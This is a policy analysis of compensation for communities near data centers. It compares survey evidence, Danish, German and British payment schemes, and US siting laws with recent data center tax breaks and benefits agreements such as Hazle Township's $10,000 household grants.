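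Describing the harms differently doesn't reduce opposition much either. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter*, gave 2,247 registered voters the monthly water and electricity use of a Microsoft data center in Iowa. A third of them also learned that its 11.5 million gallons of water would supply seven golf courses, and another third that its electricity would supply 100,000 homes. More than 60 percent of each group were opposed. The experiment varied only the comparisons, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a site that used less water.

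The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans in which expected quality of life was nearly three times as important to people's support for a data center as anything else measured, including electricity prices. This result may be partly circular, because someone who dislikes a project for any reason is likely to say it would make the community a worse place to live.

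The Salata Institute's researcher concluded that people judge data centers much as they judge other big industrial projects. The University of Virginia institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reported nearly the opposite, based on an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. It found that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but judged data centers by their opinion of the AI industry. Both conclusions could have been right at the time, since opposition grew so much in between. If the later finding holds, quieter fans or larger payments would not address many opponents' objections.

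The operator's nationality can also matter. In a German experiment that varied the features of proposed data centers, people strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones. The effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices, according to *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*. An American company might therefore have to offer a German town more than a German company would for the same noise.

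Residents also care about whether anyone listens to them. *Responsible Data-Centre Siting* surveyed 204 adults about a real proposal in Potters Bar, north of London. It found that 62 percent opposed the project and 80 percent felt that residents' views received little or no consideration. The sample is small, but the complaint resembles the one in Buan, where the promised money did not make up for the lack of a vote.

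### Why people ask for more than they would pay

People usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In an experiment published in 1990, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave mugs to some participants at random. The owners typically wanted about $7 to sell their mugs, while people without one would pay about $3. Horowitz and McConnell (2002) reviewed dozens of such comparisons and found that the amount people demanded was, on average, about seven times what they would pay. The ratio was about three for ordinary goods and about ten for public ones such as clean air. The ratio was no larger in hypothetical surveys than in experiments with real money, so people aren't just exaggerating to interviewers.

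Limited income explains part of the gap, as with the retired couple beside the chillers. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap also depends on whether money can buy a substitute. Money can replace a lost mug but not the quiet of a particular garden. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Researchers still argue about how much this tendency matters, because Plott and Zeiler (2005) found that the gap for mugs disappeared when participants had clear instructions and practice, which few people have in selling quiet.

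The gap matters for any scheme that pays neighbors the fall in their home's price. Schlauch and Greenhill's estimate implies a payment of $25,200 for a $350,000 house within a mile of a large data center. Suppose a household there would pay $10,000 to avoid the noise. If it would need three times as much to accept the noise, the payment falls $4,800 short of the required $30,000. If it would need seven times as much, the payment covers just over a third of the required $70,000. At that ratio, the payment would fully compensate only households that would pay $3,600 or less for quiet.

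The survey answers suggest a similar problem. Middle-income non-supporters wanted a median of $25,000 in exchange for their support, so paying each of them $25,200 would satisfy only about half, even before allowing for how close they live. Two adults in the same house who each wanted $25,000 would together need about twice the payment for their house.

A developer who pays owners for the fall in house prices repays a loss of wealth, which they can fairly claim whether or not they support the project, but that payment may not be enough for the neighbors to agree to the noise. A scheme could pay every nearby owner at least the price loss, then offer more for a voluntary noise easement or a buyout. Roughly one in five people say no realistic sum would win their support, so some households would probably refuse every offer. The only real remedies for them are a quieter design or a site farther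 away.

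## How earlier compensation schemes for wind, waste and nuclear sites worked

Developers of wind farms, landfills and nuclear waste stores have been paying neighbors and host towns for decades. These schemes show how people respond to actual payments, which surveys can't. Some schemes repaid losses without making the facility much more popular, and no facility was ever built under one carefully designed law.

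### Denmark's four payments

Denmark has the most complete scheme. Since 2009, developers of new wind farms have had to compensate neighbors for lost house value. In June 2020 the country added a right for the nearest homeowners to sell to the developer, a yearly bonus for nearby households and a fund for the wider community. The Danish Energy Agency administers all four measures, which also cover solar farms, and the developer pays for them.

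A household's rights depend on its distance from the nearest turbine, measured in turbine heights. For a turbine 150 meters tall, the zones are:

| Distance from the turbine | What the household can get |
|---|---|
| Under 600 m (4 heights) | Nobody may live here |
| 600 to 900 m (4 to 6 heights) | Free claim for lost value, option to sell, yearly bonus |
| 900 to 1,200 m (6 to 8 heights) | Claim for lost value with a fee, yearly bonus |
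| Over 1,200 m | Claim for lost value with a fee |

The fee is DKK 4,000 (about $600), and owners get it back if their claim succeeds. For solar farms, the free claim, the option to sell and the bonus apply only within 200 meters.

Energistyrelsen's *Informationsmøde om nye vindmøller og solceller*, a standard letter to neighbors, explains how homeowners can claim compensation for lost property value. The developer holds a public meeting during planning, and owners then have eight weeks to file a claim. After the turbines start running, an independent valuation authority inspects each house. If it finds a loss of more than 1 percent of the home's value, the developer has to pay. Owners who win an award and live within six times the turbine's height can make the developer buy the house instead, usually until a year after the turbines first produce electricity.

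Under the older rules, valuers usually made their estimates before construction. Now they can see and hear the turbines first, which should make the estimates more accurate. But owners may wait several years for the inspection, and those who have to move before then can't yet use the option to sell. They can make a private deal with the developer, but they then give up the right to an independent valuation.

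The bonus is each household's share of the electricity that the wind farm sells:

bonus = (9.75 kW ÷ wind farm's capacity) × yearly output × electricity price

In an example from Energistyrelsen, the Danish Energy Agency, a 65-megawatt wind farm produces 233 million kilowatt-hours a year and sells them at DKK 0.46 each. Each household gets about DKK 16,000 ($2,500) a year, tax-free. Over 25 years at 5 percent interest, those payments have a present value of about DKK 225,000.

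The money goes to whoever lives in the house, so tenants get it too. Energistyrelsen's *Notat om VE-bonusordning* (2019) had proposed paying residents instead of owners. Total bonuses can't exceed the value of 1.5 percent of the wind farm's capacity, which in this example is enough for exactly 100 households. If 200 households lived within eight turbine heights, each would get half as much, even though the turbines would bother each of them just as much.

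### What Danish neighbors received

Energistyrelsen's *Dataopgørelse over VE-ordningerne 2020-2025* (2026) covers about 55 wind and solar farms. By October 2025, the valuers had decided 294 claims and granted 196. The average award was about 8 percent of the home's value, or just under DKK 100,000 ($15,000).

Of the 103 wind farm claims, 87 percent succeeded, with an average award of 6 percent. Only 41 percent of the 140 solar claims succeeded, but those awards averaged 10 percent. Successful wind claims came from houses up to 2.2 kilometers away.

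The 6 percent is slightly below the 7 to 14 percent that Danish researchers estimated for a house 800 meters from a turbine. But 62 of the 103 wind claims came from homes more than six turbine heights away, where losses should be smaller, so the lower figure doesn't show that the valuers awarded too little.

Owners used only 18 of the 64 options to sell whose deadlines had passed, which required developers to buy DKK 34 million worth of houses. If the developers resold those houses at a 9 percent discount, the average award for homes at that distance, their net cost would be about DKK 3 million plus fees.

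Many eligible households never used the schemes. The valuers assessed only 30 percent of the homes that could claim for free, and 40 to 50 percent of the homes in the bonus zones received a bonus in 2024. Some owners had made private deals or leased land to the developer, and some houses were empty, but others may not have applied. Energistyrelsen's *Evaluering af VE-ordningerne* (2026) notes that the law doesn't require anyone to remind neighbors about the bonus after the public meeting, which can be years before the turbines start. Automatic payments would avoid this problem.

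The bonus also varies with the price of power. Under an older, less generous rate, wind farm neighbors who received it got an average of about DKK 8,500 for 2023 and DKK 7,000 for 2024.

In Denmark, more of the recorded money went to communities than to homeowners. Developers paid DKK 123 million into community funds for 55 wind and solar farms, or about DKK 2.2 million per farm. Awards for lost house value came to DKK 19.4 million across 36 projects, or about DKK 540,000 per project. Private deals with homeowners would narrow that gap, but the Danish Energy Agency (Energistyrelsen) doesn't know how many there were.

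Municipalities spent the funds on things like village halls, sports grounds and nature trails, and about 80 percent of the money went to projects within 5 kilometers of the wind or solar farm. The state will give 40 municipalities another DKK 208.7 million in 2027 for hosting wind and solar power, according to B.T.'s *Landkommuner får millioner for vindmøller og solceller* (2026). Taxpayers, not developers, will fund that payment.

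### Whether Danes found the payments fair

The Danish schemes have done little to increase local support, although they were supposed to. In Energistyrelsen's *Evaluering af vedvarende energiordninger* (2025), the consultancy Rambøll asked more than 5,000 people to imagine a wind or solar farm near their home. It told randomly chosen groups about one of the four schemes, all four, or none, then asked them to rate their support from 0 to 10.

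Among people who didn't yet live near a wind or solar farm, average support was 4.6 in the comparison group, 5.1 among those who learned about the option to sell, and 4.9 among those who learned about the bonus. The other schemes made no significant difference. Support was only 4.7 among those who heard about all four together, which is odd, since that package included the option to sell. Perhaps a long list of remedies makes the harm sound worse, or the difference may be chance.

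Among people who already lived near a wind or solar farm, none of the schemes had a significant effect. The unhappiest neighbors may have moved away before the survey. Rambøll also told people that they would see the turbine or panels but not hear them, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to compensation for a constant hum.

People also gave the schemes low marks as fair compensation for the nuisance, rating all four between 2.5 and 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. The option to sell and the payment for lost value scored highest, and the community fund scored lowest.

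Earlier interviews suggest why. *Distributive fairness and local acceptance of wind turbines* (Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen, 2020) studied three Danish wind projects under the previous rules. Residents complained about unequal access, secrecy and how decisions were made, and some saw the payments as bribery. The previous rules also required developers to offer local people shares in the wind farm. *Wind farm acceptance for sale?* (2018) found that people's values and existing opinions of a project made that offer less effective.

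A University of Copenhagen dissertation, *Compensation mechanisms and local acceptance of wind energy projects*, also concluded that the older payments didn't make residents think a project was fair, but suggested that they might help people come to terms with it afterwards. Several of the ten local politicians whom Rambøll interviewed called the payments a safety net that made it easier to approve projects some residents would dislike.

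The politicians complained mostly that the payments were too low and that the distance limits paid one household and not another with much the same nuisance, which could set neighbors against each other. Some wanted payments that shrink gradually with distance.

Green Power Denmark, an industry association, had objected when the government proposed raising the payments, arguing that nobody had yet investigated whether the existing ones worked (quoted in DK Havenergi). Rambøll's results support the industry's position if the payments are meant to win people over, but not if they are meant to compensate people for their losses.

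### Flat rates in Germany and Britain

Sending a valuer to every house is slow, so other countries pay by formula. Since 2021, German law has let wind farm operators pay up to 0.2 euro cents per kilowatt-hour to municipalities with land within 2.5 kilometers of a turbine. A turbine that produces 15 million kilowatt-hours a year can therefore bring in:

15 million × €0.002 = €30,000 a year

The municipalities divide the money by how much of the surrounding circle each one covers. If 60 percent of the circle lies in one municipality and 40 percent in the next, they get €18,000 and €12,000. This rule is sensible for any facility near a border, including a data center, whose noise can reach people in the next county even though usually only the county it sits in collects its property tax.

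The German formula uses only the turbine's metered output and its location. A council can predict this income better than a Danish household can predict its bonus, because the German payment doesn't depend on the price of power. The law also states that these offers don't count as bribery. But a council can spend the money on anything, so the household closest to the turbine may get nothing.

Germany's federal payment is voluntary, though some states have made payments compulsory. Operators of subsidized turbines can claim the money back through the subsidy system, so the public often ends up paying. Approvals of new turbines have since reached record levels, but Germany also sped up permits and made its states set aside land for wind power, so it is hard to tell whether the payments helped.

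In March 2025 the British government announced that households within 500 meters of new or upgraded transmission lines would get a flat £250 a year off their electricity bills for ten years. The scheme is too new to judge by its results, but the discount can be compared with estimated losses in house value. At 5 percent interest, the ten discounts are worth about £1,930 today. Earlier work by Tang and Gibbons put the average loss within 1.2 kilometers of a new British pylon line at about £7,800 per household. A £300,000 house within 300 meters would lose about £30,000, and the discounts would cover about 6 percent of that.

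The British discount also overpays some people. A home 450 meters from the line, behind a wood that hides the pylons, gets the same £250 as one with a pylon at the end of the garden, while a home 510 meters away with a clear view gets nothing.

A flat rate still makes sense when losses are small. A valuation that costs $1,500 is worth doing for an owner who may have lost $25,000, but not for one who may have lost $2,000. A data center scheme could value homes within half a mile individually and give households farther out a flat credit on their electricity accounts. Tenants who pay their own electricity bills would also get the credit, and nobody would have to apply for it.

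### The Massachusetts law that built nothing

The Massachusetts Hazardous Waste Facility Siting Act of 1980 required developers and host communities to negotiate compensation, with no flat rate. It drew on O'Hare's argument that compensation could overcome local opposition.

A developer chose a site and notified the state, and a state council screened the proposal. The town then appointed a committee, which could use state grants to hire its own experts, and negotiated safety measures and compensation with the developer. Neighboring towns could also ask for compensation. If the talks failed, an arbitrator could impose the terms.

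Developers never built a hazardous waste facility under the law because every proposal collapsed, even though the town had expert help, a formal role and a way to break deadlocks. In principle, these provisions solve many of the problems that make bargaining over data centers difficult.

The law let a town bargain over the terms but gave it very little power to refuse the facility. Once a developer had filed a proposal, the town couldn't change its zoning to keep the facility out. Residents who opposed it saw negotiating as giving in, so they fought the proposal itself through protests, lawsuits and their state representatives.

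Many residents didn't want to trade their health for money. The political scientist Kent Portney surveyed people in five Massachusetts communities and reported in 1985 that offers of compensation changed few opponents' minds. Measures that reduced the danger, such as regular safety inspections, were more persuasive than most kinds of payment.

Weak demand probably contributed to the failure. Companies could send their hazardous waste to other states, and many were learning to produce less of it, so developers had less reason to keep fighting for a site. A different law might not have produced many facilities either.

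### What raised landfill fees

Compensation has worked better for ordinary landfills. Wisconsin passed a law in the early 1980s that resembles the Massachusetts one. Local committees negotiate with the landfill company, and if they can't agree, a state board picks one side's final offer in full, which encourages both sides to make reasonable offers. Most negotiations have ended in agreement, and companies have opened or expanded many landfills. The agreements often guarantee the value of the nearest homes.

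Wisconsin's towns couldn't simply refuse either, so the lack of a veto can't fully explain what happened in Massachusetts. People are usually less afraid of household garbage than of toxic chemicals, and many of the Wisconsin projects were expansions of landfills that neighbors already knew.

Landfill companies commonly pay a host fee, a fixed amount for each ton of waste. Pennsylvania has required at least $1 a ton since 1988. At that rate, a landfill that takes 2,000 tons a day for 300 days pays its host municipality $600,000 a year. More waste brings more trucks and a larger fee, so the payment matches the nuisance better than a fixed grant would. But inflation has cut the value of a 1988 dollar by more than half, so a fee meant to last for decades should rise with prices.

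Jenkins, Maguire and Morgan (2004), in *Host Community Compensation and Municipal Solid Waste Landfills*, compared the compensation paid to host communities at 104 of the largest privately owned landfills in the United States, using data from 1996. Communities got more when residents took part in the negotiations, when the community had hosted a landfill before, when state law set a minimum payment, and when the company had more resources.

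These are correlations, so they may have other explanations. Residents may be more likely to join the talks when a landfill is especially large or unpleasant, and the company might have paid more for such a landfill anyway. Still, it is plausible that a council facing angry residents finds it harder to accept a low offer, and that a community negotiating its second contract knows better what the company can afford.

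Experience matters, so a county negotiating over its first data center is at a disadvantage against a company that may have signed dozens of agreements. A state could reduce that disadvantage by setting a minimum payment and publishing every agreement, so that each county could see what others got.

### Towns that could say no

Some of the most feared facilities have found willing hosts after communities got a real chance to refuse. In the early 1980s, the Canadian province of Alberta invited communities to volunteer for a hazardous waste plant and let them drop out. The town of Swan Hills voted 79 percent in favor in 1982, and the plant opened in 1987. Massachusetts couldn't place the same kind of facility anywhere during the 1980s.

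Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, gave up on two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, after their residents voted no in 1995 and 1997. It later narrowed its search to Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which both already had nuclear plants. In 2009 it agreed with them on about 2 billion kronor of local investment, with three-quarters going to the municipality that did not get the waste. The reasoning was that the host would benefit anyway from the jobs and construction. SKB chose Östhammar, whose council approved the plan in 2020.

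Compensating for harm would require the reverse of the Swedish split, which made sense only because both municipalities saw the repository as an economic gain. Few towns are likely to see a data center that way once construction ends.

These successes also make a right to refuse look more effective than it is. The communities that accepted were probably unusually willing, as in Gyeongju, the South Korean city that won a contest to host nuclear waste. A right to refuse helps a developer find such places, but it doesn't make other communities more willing.

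| Scheme | Could the host community refuse? | Who set the payment? | Who got the money? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish wind and solar farms | Yes, through planning | Independent valuers and formulas | Nearby households and a local fund | Many owners compensated, little effect on support |
| Massachusetts hazardous waste | Hardly | Negotiation, then an arbitrator | Host and neighboring towns | Nothing built |
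| Wisconsin landfills | Hardly | Negotiation, then a state board | Host towns and often the nearest owners | Many landfills opened or expanded |
| Swedish nuclear waste | Yes | Negotiation | Two candidate municipalities | Host approved |

A data center scheme seems to need an independent assessor to decide how much compensation is owed, but shouldn't expect one to win the town's consent. In Denmark, independent valuers spare a family from arguing with the developer's own appraiser about how much value its house has lost. Massachusetts also had a neutral arbitrator, but people who rejected the whole project didn't care who would set the price.

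Councils and residents can prefer different kinds of payment. *What shapes municipalities' perceptions of fairness in windpower developments?* found that payment, particularly through property tax, was decisive when Norwegian municipalities agreed to host wind farms. Danish residents, by contrast, rated a community fund lowest and the two schemes for individual owners highest. A developer who pays only the council may therefore get its permit without reducing the anger of the nearest households.

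Communities can also lose trust in a facility's safety after agreeing to host it. In 1996 the Swan Hills plant leaked toxic chemicals, and officials warned people to limit how much local game and fish they ate. The town had voted overwhelmingly for the plant and could not reverse that decision. Few people fear a comparable accident at a data center, but residents may well doubt a company's promises about turbine exhaust or noise. To address those doubts, an agreement can fund independent monitors and require the company to pay more and cut back its operations when it exceeds the limits.

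## Payments and deals offered to data center communities

Communities in the United States get whatever the tax laws require data centers to pay and whatever their officials can negotiate. No independent valuer decides what a data center owes its neighbors. The biggest payments so far are ordinary local taxes.

### How much local taxes bring in

Loudoun County, Virginia, has more than 25 million square feet of data centers, according to *Before Breaking Ground*, a September 2026 guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists. Virginia's legislative auditor put the data centers' share of local revenue at 31 percent in 2024. County officials have since put it at nearly 40 percent of the general fund and almost half of property tax revenue. These figures cover different years and use different totals.

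Loudoun cut its real estate tax rate by 37 percent, from $1.285 per $100 of value in 2011 to $0.805 in 2025. Homeowners saved less than 37 percent because their houses became more valuable. The owner of a house that rose from $450,000 to $800,000 would have paid $5,783 in 2011 and $6,440 in 2025. Still, without the data centers, the county would have had to charge residents much more or spend much less.

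A family living beside a data center's cooling fans pays the same tax rate as one at the other end of the county. Tax revenue from data centers can also shrink quickly, because much of it comes from a tax on servers, which lose value within a few years. For example, a county might tax servers at $4 per $100 of assessed value, and assess them at half their cost in the first year and a tenth in the fifth. A company with $1 billion of servers would then pay $20 million in the first year and $4 million in the fifth, unless it bought new ones.

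*Want an animal shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes Ellendale, North Dakota, a town of 1,100 people where the mayor expects a data center to increase the tax base from $3.5 million to $37 million within three years. The town did not formally bargain with the developer. It plans to improve its senior center and ambulance hall, and residents are saving money on energy. But some rents have doubled, pushing out families who will get nothing from the new tax revenue, and there is a constant hum at the edge of town.

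### Tax breaks that exceed the payments

Many places give up much of the tax revenue from a data center to attract it. In 2025 Kansas created a 20-year exemption from state and local sales taxes for data centers that cost more than $250 million. In Marysville, Ohio, each new building on one site is exempt from property tax for 15 years, and the developer makes an annual payment that starts at an estimated $1.2 million.

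El Paso, Texas, agreed to refund 80 percent of the city property tax on a data center. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the city and county incentives together are worth about $110 million for the first phase. The agreement requires 50 full-time jobs, so the incentives for the first phase alone come to about $2.2 million per job.

In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, a data center developer will pay $18 million into a community fund over the life of the project. The city will refund an estimated $529 million in property taxes over 20 years, about 29 times as much.

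Whether that is a bad deal depends on whether the company would have come anyway. The Federation expects the data center to generate up to $1 billion in property taxes. If that is the total before the refund, and p is the chance that the company would have built there without one, the city can expect:

with the refund: $1,000 million − $529 million + $18 million = $489 million

without the refund: p × $1,000 million

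The refund helps the city's budget only if p is below 49 percent. Studies usually find that tax breaks have little effect on where companies go, which suggests that p is often higher. But a city whose neighbors all offer refunds may fear being the only one that doesn't.

The developer of a data center in Festus, Missouri, will pay the city $40 million over ten years and $5 million for a fire station, but only if it receives a tax break on its equipment. The break covers all of the tax on the equipment for the first five years, 95 percent for the next ten and 75 percent for the ten after that. If the equipment's taxable value stayed constant, the developer would avoid 88 percent of the tax over 25 years.

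In St. Louis, by contrast, the developer agreed to seek no subsidies and to pay $30 per square foot, or almost $16 million. The city expects $432 million in revenue from the project over ten years, so the ordinary taxes would be worth 27 times as much as the special payment.

Payments can also fund different public services than the taxes they replace. In Warrenton, Missouri, most local bodies will receive only 25 percent of the equipment tax they would have collected. The developer will pay an extra $45 million to the sheriff's department over 15 years, but just $100,000 to the school district.

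### What ten agreements contain

The Federation of American Scientists compared ten deals, including those in Cedar Rapids, Marysville, El Paso, Festus, St. Louis and Warrenton. The other four are in Lancaster, Pennsylvania; DeKalb, Illinois; Pima County, Arizona; and Frederick County, Maryland. The Federation describes all ten as executed agreements, though some of the St. Louis terms may still be under negotiation and its Warrenton document is a cost-benefit analysis.

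The agreements cover money more often than harm. Nine of the ten deal with taxes and eight with financial contributions, but only six mention water, five mention noise and three mention lighting. Air pollution is not one of the review's categories, although Festus and St. Louis require cleaner backup generators.

Most of the noise terms are weak. Only two of the five set a decibel limit: 60 at the nearest residential property line in Festus, and 55 at the site boundary in Frederick County. A constant hum at those limits would have a day-night level of about 66 and 61 decibels, respectively, above the 60 that Nelson Acoustics considers the limit for city living. The hum would be quieter at homes farther away.

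Lancaster's agreement has no decibel limit, and the city can make a noise complaint only once every two years. St. Louis has no limit either, but it requires sound barriers and a yearly report by an independent noise tester.

Lancaster's water terms are much firmer. They limit the developers to 20,000 gallons a day and require closed-loop cooling. In Pima County, the developer must cool with air and use only about as much water as an ordinary commercial building.

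Only one of the terms the Federation describes, a home sale option in Festus, directly offers money to the nearest households. Owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet of the site can choose to sell from the first project permit until three years after the data center gets permission to open. They can therefore hear the equipment before deciding, as neighbors of Danish wind farms can. The option does not help tenants or people living just beyond 1,000 feet.

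Some deals are much easier to enforce than others. Lancaster's $20 million is backed by a letter of credit, which commits a bank to pay if the developer doesn't. Half the money is for a community foundation and half is for a clean energy fund. If the Marysville data center shuts for more than a year, the city can recover up to all of the waived taxes for that year and the previous two. In Pima County, the payment figures are only projections, and the developer decides whether to spend the money.

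The Federation's descriptions suggest that some of the agreements have binding job requirements, although it concludes that none does. El Paso can reduce the company's tax refund if the company misses its jobs target, and Warrenton's developer has to make extra payments if it falls short.

Many developers can transfer their obligations to another company without asking the host community. In Marysville, the original developer can also escape liability by giving notice. It is unclear how well the terms for closing a data center would work, because several people the Federation interviewed had never heard of one shutting down.

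Few residents can check any of this. When the Federation published *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* in August 2026, Lancaster's was the only signed data center agreement that anyone had posted publicly. The Federation got the others through public records requests. In DeKalb, the city must let the company review such requests and decide what to black out or withhold, and the company covers the city's legal costs if somebody sues for the documents.

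### A $110 million package in Maryland

Frederick County's agreement is one of the most generous of the ten. The developer will contribute more than $110 million for school renovations, parks, a training center, fire engines, farmland preservation and other projects. The county can move money among these projects without the developer's consent.

In return, the county will freeze its zoning rules for the project during construction. If the county later passes a law that restricts the use of the site or makes the data center harder to build, it breaks the contract. The developer is therefore buying protection from new rules, and the price has no stated connection to house values, noise or pollution. If the first buildings are louder than expected, the county may not be able to tighten its rules for the rest without paying damages.

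The agreement reduces some of the harm directly. The developer accepted the 55-decibel limit, although zoning would have allowed 70. It will also pay for a system that supplies up to 5.3 million gallons of treated wastewater a day for cooling. Once the system is running, the site's maximum drinking water use will fall from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000. This may be worth more than a renovated park to people who share the county's water supply.

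Opponents wanted a referendum in November 2026 on the 2,614-acre zone where the county allows data centers, but Maryland's Supreme Court blocked it, holding that voters cannot overturn zoning ordinances by referendum. Under the package terms that the Federation describes, no money goes directly to households, so people next to the site will share the benefits with the whole county.

### A recreation center in Michigan

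The $10 million gift in Saline, Michigan, came after the decision to build. In 2025, the leaders of Saline Township, which is governed separately from the nearby city of Saline, voted to block a data center for OpenAI's Stargate project. The developer sued, and the township settled. The project has since grown to $43 billion, according to Hoplamazian.

In a settlement, Saline Township got a few million dollars for emergency services, farmland preservation and community projects. Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed* reports that the settlement also bans expansion beyond the approved plan, requires the developer to monitor the aquifer, and keeps buildings at least 75 feet from property lines and township roads.

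The developer also promised that the site would be "no louder than a household refrigerator." That is easier to imagine than a decibel figure, but refrigerators vary in loudness, and the promise is hard to enforce unless the contract sets a decibel limit and a place to measure it.

The city's mayor, Brian Marl, organized a lunch with Oracle and the other developers once it was clear that construction would go ahead. He showed them the city's recreation center and described the work it needed. Shortly before the groundbreaking, the companies called to offer $10 million, which will help pay for renovated locker rooms, a waterfall and a lazy river.

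The $10 million gift equals about 0.02 percent of the project's cost, but it is not small compared with the likely loss in house values. If a large data center lowers the price of homes within a mile by 7.2 percent, as Schlauch and Greenhill estimate, $10 million would cover the loss on almost 400 houses worth $350,000 each. A farming township may not have that many houses within a mile of the site, so the companies could perhaps have compensated every nearby owner with the money they spent on the recreation center.

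The size of the gift wasn't based on measured harm. Marl still gets calls from residents who want to stop the project, and doubts that the gift changed local feelings much.

Companies have offered money for other unrelated causes. Compass Datacenters gave $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. In Osage County, Oklahoma, a volunteer fire department turned down $250,000 from Google, more than its annual budget, because of the community's concerns about a data center. The nearby city of Sand Springs had annexed the site and negotiated its own tax agreement. One county commissioner said Google cut the county out after commissioners objected to its offer of a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

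### The $10,000 offer in Hazle Township

The best-known offer of cash to households is in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, which has about 10,460 residents. In January 2025 the developer NorthPoint proposed 15 data center buildings there, on 1,280 acres near an interstate highway. The township's supervisors rejected the plan that November, and NorthPoint went to court.

The Dallas Post, a local newspaper, reported that in May 2026, while the case was still pending, NorthPoint offered a $30 million fund to offset possible increases in utility bills and pay for community projects. By late June, NorthPoint had raised the offer to $165 million. The expected noise had not increased in proportion, so the larger offer probably reflects how much NorthPoint wanted approval.

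Times Leader's *The proposal includes $10,000 grants to every eligible household* describes the larger offer. Households would get $45 million, enough for 4,500 grants of $10,000 that they could spend as they liked. Another $15 million would go to community programs. The township would receive $7 million a year for 15 years, a total of $105 million, which could help it set up a police force and reduce trash fees.

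At 5 percent interest, the township's 15 payments are worth about $73 million today, so the whole package is worth at most $133 million. NorthPoint would pay the households only when the first building received its occupancy certificate. If that took three years, each $10,000 payment would be worth about $8,600 today.

NorthPoint also promised to use treated wastewater for cooling, to keep noise at the property line no louder than a dishwasher, and to put every building more than 1,500 feet from the nearest house. The township was considering a county model ordinance that recommends 2,000 feet for the largest data centers, according to Audacy's *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules*.

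Many residents rejected the money. One person on an opposition group's Facebook page called it bribery. In the New York Post article *Everyone in a Pennsylvania town gets $10K if data center is built*, Herzlich (2026) quotes Ed Negra, a retired homeowner who thought the offer would backfire by making people suspicious. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher who lives near the site, said the payment would not cover the fall in his property's value. Other residents worried about noise, light, or AI taking jobs. Nobody seems to have polled the township, so it is unclear how many residents would refuse.

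The word "bribe" fits only loosely, because the offer doesn't depend on how anyone votes or speaks. But each household would get $10,000 only if the township approved the project, which gives residents a reason to press the supervisors to approve it. The township would also get money, which gives the supervisors a reason unrelated to the site to approve the project.

NorthPoint has not won approval. A county judge ruled that the project needed to go through the township's zoning hearing board, and NorthPoint appealed to a state court, according to Baxtel's *Project Hazelnut*. The month after the ruling, the supervisors suspended parts of their zoning ordinance for 180 days to write rules for data centers. Households have not received the $10,000 because no building has opened.

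### Whether $10,000 covers the loss

The table compares the $10,000 offer with estimates of how much data centers lower house prices. For each estimate, it shows the most expensive home whose loss in value the offer would cover, and the loss on a $200,000 home.

| Estimated fall in price | Highest home value covered | Loss on a $200,000 home |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Liu, middle of range, within 1.5 miles) | $667,000 | $3,000 |
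| 3% (Schlauch and Greenhill, average within 3 miles) | $333,000 | $6,000 |
| 6.8% (study described by The Close, near hyperscale sites) | $147,000 | $13,600 |
| 7.2% (Schlauch and Greenhill, within 1 mile) | $139,000 | $14,400 |

So Fasnacht could easily be right about his own house, while most owners farther away would receive more than they lost. A campus of 15 buildings might also lower prices more than the average data center in these studies.

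NorthPoint could use the same $45 million to pay much more to the people closest to the site. If 300 of the 4,500 households lived within a mile, paying each of them the $60,000 that the retired couple beside the chillers wanted would cost $18 million. The remaining $27 million would give every other household about $6,400.

The grants are also poorly timed. Home prices near recent data centers have fallen mostly when the projects were announced, but the grants would come only when a building opened. An owner who sold at a loss in 2026 would probably get nothing, while the buyer might get both the discount and $10,000, depending on how NorthPoint defines an eligible household. People in neighboring Sugarloaf Township, whose name appears in the opposition group's name, would get no grant.

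The offer also looks low as a price for consent. Non-supporters in the University of Virginia institute's survey wanted a median of $10,000 for each resident, so a couple might want $20,000. The average household income in Hazle is about $60,000, and people at that income level asked for the least, so residents with higher incomes would probably want more.

### Trump's call for a dividend

President Trump made payments like these a national issue on October 21, 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections. He wrote on social media that once very unpopular data centers had become "extremely popular" after a financial deal, according to TechSpot's *Trump tells data center companies to make financial deals with local communities* (2026). He urged companies to pay a "dividend" to the community, to individuals or to both. The day before, he told reporters that residents or local teachers could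 receive the money, according to The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026).

Trump called for data center developers to pay host communities but did not say how much they should pay, who should qualify or where he had seen opinion change, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026). He may have been thinking of Richland Parish, Louisiana, where, according to Hoplamazian, teachers got $50,000 bonuses from Meta. The bonuses may well have improved the teachers' opinion of the data center, but most residents are not teachers.

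The evidence from Hazle and Saline doesn't support Trump's claim. Nearly all of the year's ballot measures went against data centers, but they don't test the claim directly because hardly any of the voters were choosing whether to accept a specific payment.

The post did not oblige anyone to pay, so developers and local officials still had to negotiate their own deals. On November 17, the borough council in Olyphant, Pennsylvania, voted 5 to 2 to settle with a developer and accept a $101 million benefits agreement. *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents* (Bolus, 2026) reports that the agreement leaves out the local school district and that residents begged the council not to approve the deal. The money plainly hadn't won those residents over to the project.

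The sums vary widely even within Pennsylvania. In September, supervisors in Middlesex Township approved a project in a planned 16-building complex with a $14 million agreement, according to WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026). NorthPoint offered Hazle almost 12 times as much for a 15-building campus. The harm probably doesn't differ by that much between the two places. Differences in bargaining power and in what each developer stands to gain more likely explain the gap.

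### The argument over benefits agreements

Supporters of community benefits agreements, including writers at Brookings, say that a contract can secure commitments that zoning can't. A zoning ordinance applies to every data center in a district, whereas a contract can limit the water use of one site or require one company to pay for a fire engine. Officials who described their own agreements to the Federation of American Scientists stressed that a contract should add to an ordinance, not replace it.

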